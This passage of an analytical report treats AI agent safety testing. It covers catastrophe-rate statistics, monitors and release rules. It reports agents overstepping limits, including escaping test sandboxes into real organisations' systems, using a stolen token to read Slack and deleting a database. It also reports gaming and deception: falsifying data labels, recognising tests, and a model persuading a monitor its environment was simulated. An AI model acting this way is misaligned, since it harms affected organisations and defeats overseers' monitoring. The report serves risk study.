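Mulloy could impose and waive the constraint, and he was also responsible for having the boosters ready to fly. After the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended giving such powers to an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority would grant waivers of technical standards, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly.

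NASA responded by creating Technical Authorities for engineering, safety and health. According to NASA's *General FAQs*, a disagreement between them and a project's managers rises one level at a time, if necessary to the NASA administrator. The administrator decides, so the Technical Authorities don't have an absolute veto.

The administrator had to make such a decision in June 2006, before the shuttle Discovery's flight. Foam from Columbia's fuel tank had destroyed that shuttle, and engineers worried that more could break off the ice-frost ramps, which insulated metal fittings on Discovery's tank. Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, reports that NASA classed the danger as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that catastrophic damage was probable over about 100 flights. NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, refused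 to approve the launch and said in a joint statement that NASA should redesign the ramps first (NASA, 2006).

The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He disagreed with the classification and argued that the crew could shelter on the space station and wait for rescue if foam damaged the shuttle. He also said openly that NASA had to accept some risk to the programme to finish the station before the shuttle retired in 2010. O'Connor and Scolese wrote on the launch certificate that they were "no-go" but wouldn't appeal because they saw a threat to the vehicle but not the crew.

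Discovery flew in July and returned safely, but this doesn't show that Griffin was right. If "probable" means an even chance over 100 flights, the risk was about 0.7% per flight, so a safe return was very likely whoever was right. Over the 17 or so flights that NASA still planned, the same risk adds up to about 11%. The crew's fallback was a rescue shuttle, but it would have had the same ramps, and O'Connor agreed that launching it would be a difficult decision.

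The override was still much better than the waivers before Challenger. Griffin attended the review, heard the objections firsthand, and accepted the risk in his own name. An organisation deploying an agent could adopt the same procedure. The person who can block a release shouldn't be responsible for revenue or the release date, and only a named superior should be able to overrule them, in writing, with an estimate of how many extra catastrophes to expect. Schedule pressure can still decide the outcome, as it partly did in 2006, but its influence is visible to everyone.

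The drawback of independence is that a safety officer who gets blamed for every deleted database and no credit for completed tasks has a reason to prefer D. Adding more people who can block a configuration makes this worse. Suppose each of three reviewers independently blocks a dangerous configuration 60% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. Together they stop 94% of the dangerous configurations, but also 27% of the sound ones. A right of appeal corrects some of these mistakes, which is a good reason not to make blocking power absolute.

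Overrides should also expire. Mulloy's waivers became routine because each flight that survived made the next waiver easier to grant. An organisation that overrules a block on A could allow 500 runs and then require a new decision. Those 500 runs would still have a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe, so whoever signs the override should see that figure first.

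## How much testing does each rule need?

The amount of testing needed depends far more on whether a rule requires proof of safety than on whether it is a weighted or threshold rule. With the four example configurations, 5,000 runs of each are usually enough to pick B, either by weighing measured results or by comparing measured rates with a limit. Proving that B meets the same limit takes nearly 100,000 runs.

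### The rule of three

A configuration with a catastrophe rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of completing n independent runs without a catastrophe. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs the bound is 1 in 1,000, which is A's rate, so the record doesn't show that a configuration is safer than A. A bound of 1 in 5,000 takes about 15,000 clean runs.

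A safe configuration can easily fail this test. B's true rate is half the limit, but it would complete 15,000 runs without a catastrophe only 22% of the time. The organisation can give B a better chance by running a longer test and allowing some catastrophes. The exact binomial bound for k catastrophes in n runs is the rate at which k or fewer would occur 5% of the time. These tests all show a rate under 1 in 5,000 with 95% confidence:

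| Catastrophes allowed | Runs needed | Chance that B passes | Chance that C passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% | 86% |
| 1 | 24,000 | 31% | 98% |
| 5 | 53,000 | 57% | Over 99% |
| 12 | 97,000 | 82% | Over 99% |

A has less than a one in a million chance of passing any of the tests. The shortest test usually rejects B and accepts C, so in practice it sets a much stricter limit than 1 in 5,000.

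The runs also have to be independent. An organisation could reach 15,000 runs by repeating 300 tasks 50 times each. If certain tasks trigger the catastrophe and the rest never do, the test has sampled just 300 cases, and finding no catastrophes shows only that fewer than 1% of tasks are dangerous.

### What each rule has to find out

The threshold rule requires knowing whether each configuration's catastrophe rate is above or below the threshold. The safety-first rule requires ranking the configurations by catastrophe rate. The weighted rule requires estimates of those rates that are precise enough to identify the best configuration at the organisation's L. The table gives the chance that each rule leads to the same choice as it would if the organisation knew the true rates. The calculations assume that the success rates are known and that, except where proof is required, the organisation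 treats measured catastrophe rates as the true rates.

| Rule | Right choice | With 5,000 runs of each | With more runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, L = $5,000 | B | 90% | – |
| Threshold of 1 in 5,000, measured rate | B | 87% | 93% with 15,000 |
| Threshold of 1 in 5,000, 95% proof | B | 0% | 82% with 97,000 |
| Safety first, without D | C | 38% | 95% with 40,000 |
| Weighted, L = $200,000 | C | 37% | 92% with 100,000 |

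The weighted rule and the threshold rule need similar amounts of testing if both use measured rates. But a configuration whose true rate is just over the limit will then pass the threshold rule about half the time.

The safety-first rule can need almost unlimited testing because it acts on any difference, however small. If two configurations have failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 12,000, each needs about 1.8 million runs for a 95% chance of ranking them correctly. With L at $5,000, that difference is worth only 8 cents a run, so the weighted rule doesn't need to tell them apart.

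Weighing needs more testing as L rises, because rarer catastrophes start to matter. With L at $200,000 and only 5,000 runs, the weighted rule picks B 60% of the time, usually because B had no catastrophes and the rule counted its rate as zero. One remedy is to add half a catastrophe to the count:

estimated rate = (k + ½) ÷ (n + 1)

After 5,000 clean runs, this gives a rate of 1 in 10,000, or $20 of expected harm per run. The organisation would then reject every configuration except D, whose rate of zero comes from its design rather than from testing.

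### Replaying logged tasks

Few organisations can write 97,000 realistic test tasks, but a developer can reuse tasks people gave to an earlier model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying information, and cuts each off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next response. AI graders then check the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new kinds. After release, the same graders check real conversations, so OpenAI can compare its forecasts with what happened.

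OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Its typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, the forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 in 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

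Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can reduce. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were not clearly more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The forecasts were closer in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least half, they were closer in 8.

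The models rarely seem to recognise the replays as tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all the traditional tests. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use.

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on what their tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI has another AI model simulate the tools, using a copy of the code as it was at the time.

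OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 logged coding tasks from its own staff. Each model produced the next turn of every task, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI defines level 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Level 4 covers behaviour within a broader misaligned plan. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 and Sol 73 times, and it flagged neither at level 4.

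Astra therefore had 53% fewer severe flags. If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 69% fewer. By Fisher's exact test, if the two models had the same rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only about 1 time in 5,000.

OpenAI used the same test in its GPT-5.6 card to compare misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, and treated a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time. OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories, up to two would appear significant on average even if nothing had changed. The Astra result is far too strong to be one of these false positives.

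The comparison is also more reliable than either rate on its own. If the simulation halves the severe flags for both models, the ratio between them stays the same. An error that affects only one model would change the ratio, and the monitor could miss more of Astra's severe actions because it relies partly on the models' written reasoning, which is less revealing for Astra. But for the true rates to be equal, the monitor would have to miss more than half of Astra's severe actions even if it caught all of Sol's.

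The same data are much less informative about whether Astra meets a limit of 1 in 5,000. Its flag rate was about 1 in 1,600, with an upper bound of about 1 in 1,200, but not every flag is a catastrophe. In one flagged case, Astra took a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. If one flag in three were a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate would be about 1 in 4,800; if one in ten were, it would be about 1 in 16,000. These rates are per turn, and a full run can have many turns.

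Testing can't reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations.

### Missed events and AI judges

The number of catastrophes found also depends on how thoroughly someone looks for them. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed past cybersecurity tests after OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, across six of 141,006 runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The test environments should have had no internet connection but did.

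Anthropic's first search, which relied on an AI agent to find runs with possible internet access, missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic noticed this only in August, while preparing files for an outside investigator. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

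Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because most of the added transcripts came from work in which such an incident was very unlikely or impossible. Neither rate can be used to predict how often an ordinary user's agent would do this. Three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely even for similar security tests, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. Counting the six runs separately would make the estimate look more precise than it is, because four of them were repeats of one test and attacked the same target.

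AI judges can miss events too. When Anthropic tried new monitors on three of the incidents, those that read the model's reasoning missed the most worrying one. The model had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor believed it. If a judge catches only a fraction d of catastrophes, the rule of three becomes:

p is at most about 3 ÷ (n × d)

A judge that catches half of them therefore doubles the test from 15,000 clean runs to 30,000.

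False alarms can also outnumber real catastrophes. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless runs, it will raise about ten false alarms for each real catastrophe over 10,000 runs of B. People can read all 11 flagged runs, but they can't read the other 9,989 to look for what the judge missed. Instead, they can estimate its miss rate by planting known catastrophes among the transcripts. If the judge catches all of 100 planted cases, the rule of three puts its miss rate at no more than 3%, provided that real catastrophes are no harder to spot than planted ones.

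### Stress tests and everyday rates

Testers can find failures faster by choosing tasks that are likely to cause them, but the resulting failure rate applies only to those tasks. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task in which it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or about 1 in 590. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate for that version at about 1 in 6,700.

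Apollo ran the task only 100 times with Sol, which was enough because Sol falsified labels in 36 of those runs. With Astra, 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsified labels.

An organisation can turn a stress test into an everyday rate if it knows how common the risky tasks are. If w is their share of everyday work:

p = w × (rate on risky tasks) + (1 − w) × (rate on ordinary tasks)

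Suppose 1% of tasks involve deleting data, and only those can cause a catastrophe. A limit of 1 in 5,000 overall is then a limit of 1 in 50 on the risky tasks, which takes about 150 clean runs to show instead of 15,000. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for rare failures. The smaller number is enough only if ordinary tasks are harmless, and showing that their catastrophe rate is below even 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs. PocketOS's agent was doing routine work when it deleted the database, so the organisation might well have classed that task as ordinary.

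Lin and colleagues propose searching through an agent's possible actions on a task instead of sampling a few runs. Their program follows many possible continuations, drops those that are too unlikely, and explores branches that look unsafe more heavily. In a test on 72 prompts with four older open models, it found unsafe behaviour that a single run had missed. The method is good for discovering that a catastrophe is possible but poor for estimating an everyday rate, because its score is the share of explored paths that are safe, and the search is weighted towards unsafe paths.

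### A staged release

Organisations can also collect evidence during real use, with people checking the results. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

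If the first 100 prescriptions are all sound, the rule of three puts the rate of bad ones below about 3%. That still allows for 12 bad prescriptions among the next 400, which the physician checks only after the system has issued them. If all 500 are sound, the bound is about 1 in 170. A system that made a dangerous mistake for 1 patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of making none in 500 prescriptions.

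The stages can therefore reveal frequent mistakes but not rare, terrible ones. That may be enough for this pilot because it covers only topical treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*), which limits the harm from a mistake. The same 500 patients would be very weak evidence of safety for a system that could prescribe opioids. To show that dangerous mistakes occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients, the physician would have to review about 30,000 patients and find none.

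### Picking the best of many

These bounds apply only to a configuration the organisation chose before seeing the results. If it tests many and picks the one with the best record, that record is partly luck. Suppose it tests 24 configurations for 3,000 runs each, and all of them are as dangerous as A. Each has a 5% chance of a clean record, but there is a 71% chance that at least one will have a clean record. The organisation would probably choose that one and believe it had found a safer configuration.

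Success rates have the same problem. If all 24 configurations truly succeed on 84% of tasks and the organisation tests each on 500, the highest measured rate will be about 87% on average.

The simplest correction is to test the winner again on new tasks and ignore its first result. Another is to divide the 5% chance of a wrong pass among the 24 candidates. Each candidate then needs about 31,000 clean runs to show a failure rate below 1 in 5,000, roughly twice as many as a candidate tested alone would need.

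The statistical method Learn Then Test can avoid that extra testing. In one version, the organisation lists the configurations before the test, starting with the one it expects to be safest. It tests them in order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first that fails. It can then deploy the best performer among those that passed. The chance that any dangerous configuration passes is at most 5%, however long the list is, because the first dangerous one must pass before any later one is tested. The method works best when the order is obvious, for example when each configuration has slightly broader permissions than the last. If the order is bad, an early failure can end testing before it reaches good configurations.

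Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested this method on AI classifiers that decide, for example, whether to allow or block a message. Each classifier gives a risk score, and the user chooses the cutoff below which items are allowed. The aim was to keep the share of allowed items that were harmful below a target. The study covered 47 combinations of classifier and dataset with six targets each, or 282 settings.

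| How the cut-off was chosen | Settings with a measurable result | Exceeded the target on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the scores at face value | 250 | 42.0% |
| Best cut-off that met the target on past data | 209 | 51.7% |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% |

The second method fails about half the time because it chooses the most permissive cut-off that just meets the target on past data, so any bad luck on new data pushes it over the target. Most of these failures were small, and the average across all settings was 1.2 percentage points over the target. Taking scores at face value produced much larger failures, up to 73 points over.

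Learn Then Test has a low failure rate partly because it often selects no cut-off. In 129 of the 282 settings, no cut-off passed, and the system fell back on blocking everything. This was most common at the strictest target, 5%, where only 10 of the 47 combinations had a cut-off that passed. A catastrophe limit of 1 in 5,000 is 250 times stricter, so an organisation with a few hundred test runs should expect nothing to pass.

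### Who has to prove what

When a test is inconclusive, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is 1 in 5,000 and each configuration gets 3,000 runs. If the organisation rejects only configurations that are clearly over the limit, with 95% confidence, it takes three catastrophes to reject one. A would have fewer than three 42% of the time, so the organisation would often deploy it. If the organisation accepts only configurations that are clearly under the limit, it would always deploy D, because 3,000 runs are too few for A, B or C to pass even without a catastrophe.

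The burden of proof also affects how much testing people do. If critics have to prove danger, a supplier benefits from a short test, as it does under an event veto, but if the supplier has to prove safety, a longer test helps a good configuration pass.

A single customer often cannot run enough tests for full proof. An organisation needs about 3N test runs without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that a deployment of N runs should cause fewer than one on average. For 100,000 runs of C, that means 300,000 test runs, in which C would have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

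This is a good reason to put most of the burden on developers, who can spread the cost of one long test over many customers. They also have the best data. Williams and colleagues tried the replay method on a public collection of older chats, as an outsider would have to, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outsider using public chats could still learn something about which model is safer, but would find it harder to prove that a model meets a limit.

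A developer's test doesn't cover extra permissions that a customer gives the agent. The customer should at least test the tasks where those permissions matter. A few hundred runs on those tasks can reveal a common failure.

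## Must one configuration do every task?

An organisation can send different tasks to different configurations, or make an agent ask a person before it takes certain actions. Either change may let it complete more tasks than it would with B, with fewer catastrophes. The gain depends on recognising which tasks or actions are dangerous.

### Routing by stakes

Suppose 90% of the organisation's tasks are low-stakes. The agent works in a test environment, and the worst it can do is destroy something that costs $200 to rebuild. The other 10% involve the live database, where a catastrophe costs $50,000. The average cost of a catastrophe is $5,180, so B is the best single configuration. But $200 is below the break-even loss between A and B ($667), and $50,000 is above the one between B and C ($15,556). The organisation should therefore send low-stakes tasks to A and high-stakes tasks to C. Over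 100,000 runs, the expected results are:

| Arrangement | Completed tasks | Low-stakes catastrophes | High-stakes catastrophes | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for everything | 90,000 | 90 | 10 | $382,000 |
| B for everything | 84,000 | 9 | 1 | $788,200 |
| C for everything | 70,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 | $694,820 |
| A for low stakes, C for high | 88,000 | 90 | 0.1 | $857,000 |

Compared with B, routing completes 4,000 more tasks and has a tenth as many high-stakes catastrophes. It also has 81 more low-stakes catastrophes, but these cost only $16,200 in total. Sending a random 90% of tasks to A and the rest to C would be much worse. It would also complete 88,000 tasks, but with about 9 high-stakes catastrophes.

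A threshold rule can reject the routed system despite this gain. The system causes about 90 catastrophes in 100,000 runs, which exceeds a limit of 1 in 5,000 if all catastrophes count equally. Separate limits for each level of severity, like the FAA's, would avoid this.

The table assumes that each configuration does equally well on both kinds of task. But high-stakes tasks may also be harder, and a cautious configuration built on a weaker model could do badly on them. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) compared agents of different sizes on search and coding tasks. The smallest agent's success rate fell from about 90% of the largest agent's on the simplest tasks to about 21% on the most complex. If C succeeded on fewer than 39% of high-stakes tasks and B still succeeded on 84%, the organisation should send those tasks to B.

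### Recognising the high-stakes tasks

Sending a low-stakes task to C by mistake loses $1.80 on average, while sending a high-stakes task to A loses $47.50. If just over 14% of the high-stakes tasks went to A, routing would be no better than using B for everything.

Tasks with uncertain stakes therefore need caution. If q is the chance that a task is high-stakes, a catastrophe has an expected cost of 200 + 49,800q dollars. By the usual break-even losses, A is best when q is under about 1%, B when it is between 1% and 31%, and C when it is higher. B is therefore the best choice for many uncertain tasks, although it is never the best when the stakes are known.

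Asking agents which of them should do a task is unreliable. In a simulation in *EAIR* (2026), three AI agents rated their own ability to review a software contract, and a coordinating agent chose a reviewer based only on these ratings. The ratings only weakly predicted actual ability. The agent that overrated itself most was one the researchers had intended to be honest.

The description of a task can also be misleading. PocketOS's agent, for example, was supposed to be working only in a test environment. It is safer to route tasks by access, with the organisation giving A credentials for the test environment only and letting only C reach the live database. A high-stakes task that goes to A by mistake should then fail without doing damage.

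### When the AI may be misaligned

An organisation may also be unsure whether an agent shares its goals. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that delegating every possible decision to an agent is rational only if the agent's goals match the user's almost perfectly. Delegating only particular kinds of decision requires a much looser match.

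In one of their examples, a person who thinks rain is 50% likely will be offered a bet on it at an unknown price. A forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain before every wet day and 40% before every dry one. Whatever the price, letting the forecaster decide is never worse on average than deciding alone. But the person would disagree with some of the forecaster's decisions. Knowing that a 60% forecast always means rain, they would pay 90 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, while the forecaster would refuse.

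Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, ask which cases to delegate to an AI that may be either fully aligned or trying to do as much harm as possible. In their model, a designer decides which patients to treat. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving one untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of each group of patients benefits, but the AI may be able to tell which individuals do. The designer fixes how many patients to treat in each group, and the AI picks which ones.

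In a group where 4/9 of patients benefit from treatment, treating nobody gives a payoff of 0. If the AI picks 4/9 of the group to treat, an aligned AI picks exactly the patients who benefit, for a payoff of 4/9, while a misaligned one picks only patients who don't, for −4/9. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when the AI's information is unrestricted, every gain in the best case along the frontier comes with an equal loss in the worst case. A designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should then not use the AI.

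A lower quota reduces the possible gain and the possible loss together, so it doesn't improve the tradeoff between them. A limit of 100 refunds a day has the same weakness, because a misaligned agent could approve 100 fraudulent ones.

Restricting the AI's information can improve the trade-off between possible gain and possible loss. Suppose the designer gives the AI only data that show every patient as still appearing to have at least a 1/3 chance of benefiting, and lets it treat 1/6 of the group. An aligned AI may still find patients who are certain to benefit, so the best case is 1/6. A misaligned AI can at worst choose patients with a 1/3 chance, so the worst case is 1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1/18. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, using the AI is worth 1/36, compared with 0 for treating nobody.

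This protection is weaker in some groups because the guaranteed minimum can't exceed the group's average. If only 1 patient in 10 benefits, a misaligned AI can always choose patients with at least a 90% chance of not benefiting. When most patients benefit, the same problem arises in choosing whom to leave untreated. The designer therefore relies on the AI most readily in groups where about half the patients benefit. If d is the distance between a group's success rate and 1/2, the model implies that the designer should use the AI only when the weight on the worst case is below 1/(1 + 2d):

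| Age group | Share who benefit | Use the AI if the worst case's weight is below |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 |

A designer with a weight of 0.6 would use the AI for the two younger groups and treat nobody over 75. If the restrictions on information stay fixed, the frontier of best-case and worst-case payoffs consists of straight segments, and its slope can change wherever the designer assigns another group to the AI.

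The model is harder to apply when an agent could delete a database. If a wrong action loses more than a right one gains, the dividing line moves from 1/2 to loss ÷ (loss + gain). For a loss of $50,000 and a gain of $10, that is 99.98%. Most high-stakes agent tasks probably fall between 1/2 and a line that high, and Fudenberg and Liang don't work out the best restrictions for groups in that range. Their misaligned AI also does harm deliberately, whereas A's catastrophes may be mistakes.

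### A shared risk budget

An organisation can also apply a safety limit to its whole workload instead of to each configuration. If each configuration must stay within 1 catastrophe in 5,000 runs, the organisation uses B for every task, which causes 10 catastrophes in 100,000 runs on average. Applying the same limit to the whole workload allows 20, so the organisation could send one task in nine to A and the rest to B, completing about 670 more tasks. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum within limits on other weighted sums, finds the best such mixture.

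Using the whole budget isn't always sensible, because the extra tasks come with 10 more catastrophes and are worth having only if each catastrophe costs less than $667. A shared budget also doesn't protect customers whose tasks go to A, where the risk is five times the limit.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, use a shared budget to choose a chatbot's answer to a prompt. Their program starts with several candidate answers and a safe refusal, and gives each a probability π so as to:

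maximise Σ πᵢMᵢ, subject to Σ πᵢΔᵢ ≤ T

Here M is how much more helpful an answer is than the refusal, Δ is how much riskier it is, and T is the budget. Under the shared budget, a borderline answer can stay in the mixture if the others are safe enough, whereas a fixed cut-off would reject every answer above a certain risk.

The researchers compared the two rules on 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 ready-made answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Both rules used the same helpfulness scores and the same risk scores from Llama Guard, an AI safety classifier. When the expected rates of unsafe answers were nearly equal (15.5% for the shared budget and 15.2% for the cut-off), the shared budget picked a safe answer for 419 requests and the cut-off did so for 292.

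This probably overstates the budget's advantage. If the cut-off picked safe answers for only 292 of 440 requests, 34% of its picks were unsafe, so the 15.2% can't describe its final picks. A stricter cut-off picked safe answers for 392 requests according to the paper's table, but 338 according to its text. Choosing the answer with the best safety score gave 436 safe picks, with slightly less informative refusals. The shared budget's results also depended heavily on T, with 419 safe picks when T was −2 but only 262 when T was 0. The experiment does show that two rules can choose very differently from identical scores. The difference largely disappeared on 100 everyday prompts, where almost every candidate was safe.

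Errors in the risk scores use up part of the budget. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that if no score is wrong by more than ε, keeping the estimated extra risk within T − 2ε keeps the true extra risk within T. Subtracting ε once is enough if the fallback's risk is known exactly, as D's is. An organisation that knows the other catastrophe rates only to within 1 in 10,000 would therefore have to cut its budget from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000, and its best choice would again be B for everything.

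*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses test data to decide when a capable model should hand over to a more cautious one. The capable model decides alone if it clearly prefers one answer to the rest. In multiple-choice tests where the more helpful answer was the less safe one, the method gave a better combination of helpfulness and safety than switching at random. A few hundred examples were enough for risk budgets of 5% or more. But the risk budget must be at least 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of examples, so a budget of 1 in 5,000 would require 4,999 examples with no failures.

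### Choosing a filter

Average performance and safety can also conflict when someone chooses the settings of a router or filter. In *STARS*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a filter that scores the risk of each action an agent proposes, then allows it, sends it for review or blocks it. They used two rules to choose from the same 2,940 combinations of settings. One rule prioritized the quality of the risk scores, and the other prioritized the quality of the final decisions.

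The two chosen filters ranked actions by risk equally well, but behaved very differently on 450 test cases from a type of attack that was absent from the tuning data:

| Priority in choosing the filter | Legitimate tasks completed | Dangerous actions caught | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores | 88.9% | 15.7% | 0% |
| Final decisions | 51.3% | 51.9% | 33.8% |

Neither filter was better at both catching dangerous actions and completing legitimate tasks. In the test, the stricter filter caught 78 more of the 216 dangerous actions but completed 88 fewer of the 234 legitimate tasks. The stricter filter was the better choice if catching a dangerous action was worth more than about 1.1 completed tasks.

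Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary work than in a test full of attacks. If they made up 1 in 1,000 cases, the stricter filter would lose about 1,040 legitimate tasks for each extra dangerous action it caught. If each legitimate task were worth $10, that filter would be worth using only if a dangerous action cost more than about $10,400. An organisation that chose a filter based on such a test, without correcting for the difference, could easily choose one that was too strict.

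### Asking for confirmation

A confirmation policy specifies when an agent should stop and get a person's approval, for example before making a purchase. OpenAI tested such a policy on the office tasks in its GPT-6 Astra card. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't reflect ordinary use.

| Model | Misaligned outcomes without policy | With policy | Unauthorised transactions without policy | With policy |
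|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy cut Sol's misaligned outcomes by more than half but made little difference to Astra's. Even with the policy, Sol did worse than Astra did without it, so switching from Sol to Astra helped more than adding the policy to Sol. The smaller Terra did better than Sol with and without the policy. Luna, the smallest, did worse than Sol without the policy and slightly better with it.

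Destructive actions fell to zero in all three GPT-5.6 models, from between 2.4% and 2.9%. Astra's rate of data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5% and its rate of service disruption from zero to 0.3%, which may be chance. OpenAI says in its announcement of Astra that additional confirmation and automated review further improved the results of both Astra and Sol. The card doesn't give completion rates or the number of approvals for the office tasks, so it doesn't show whether Sol with the policy dominates Sol without it.

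Approvals also take reviewers' time, and reviewers miss things. Suppose the organisation uses A for high-stakes tasks, and each run needs one approval, which costs 50 cents of a reviewer's time. A run earns $9 on average but causes $50 of expected harm if nobody intervenes. A is then better than C only if the reviewer stops more than 96% of the catastrophic actions.

Many users drop approvals as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may therefore have been supervising it differently, though a person watching is unlikely to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

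Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would keep the number of approvals manageable. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents using Anthropic's models, Claude classified 0.8% as irreversible, which would mean about 8 approvals per 1,000 actions. However, the agent or filter could misclassify an action. PocketOS's agent might not have requested approval if it treated the volume it was deleting as belonging only to the test environment.

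Each added part also creates a new configuration that needs its own tests. For a routed system, this means testing the router, each configuration on the tasks it will receive, and any work passed between configurations.

High-stakes tasks are the slowest to test because they are the rarest. Showing that C's catastrophe rate on them is below 1 in 50,000 takes about 150,000 runs without a catastrophe. If only one task in ten is high-stakes, the organisation would need 1.5 million logged tasks to collect that many runs. Access limits are much quicker to test because an engineer can check whether A's credentials open the live database.

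## Which rules do developers and regulators apply at release?

The companies that build the most capable AI models base their release rules mainly on what a model can do. For example, if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer has to add safeguards before releasing it. Few published rules limit how often an agent does serious damage that nobody asked for, so the published rules would be little help in choosing among configurations A, B, C and D. In 2026, the firmest response to such damage came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which paused some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' systems.

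### Five sets of rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when the company will release a model with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026), and Google DeepMind and xAI have published their own frameworks. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but following it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

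| Document | What the developer has to judge | Limit on how often a model behaves badly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Whether the safety case is adequate for each critical capability the model has reached | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether catastrophic risk is low, as argued in regular risk reports | Main claims in words, such as "low" |
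| xAI, August 2025 | Whether the model meets fixed scores on chosen tests | Answers under 1 in 20 restricted queries; dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on one test |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Whether each systemic risk is acceptable by the developer's own criteria | None required |

OpenAI's framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It defines a High and a Critical level of capability in each. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too.

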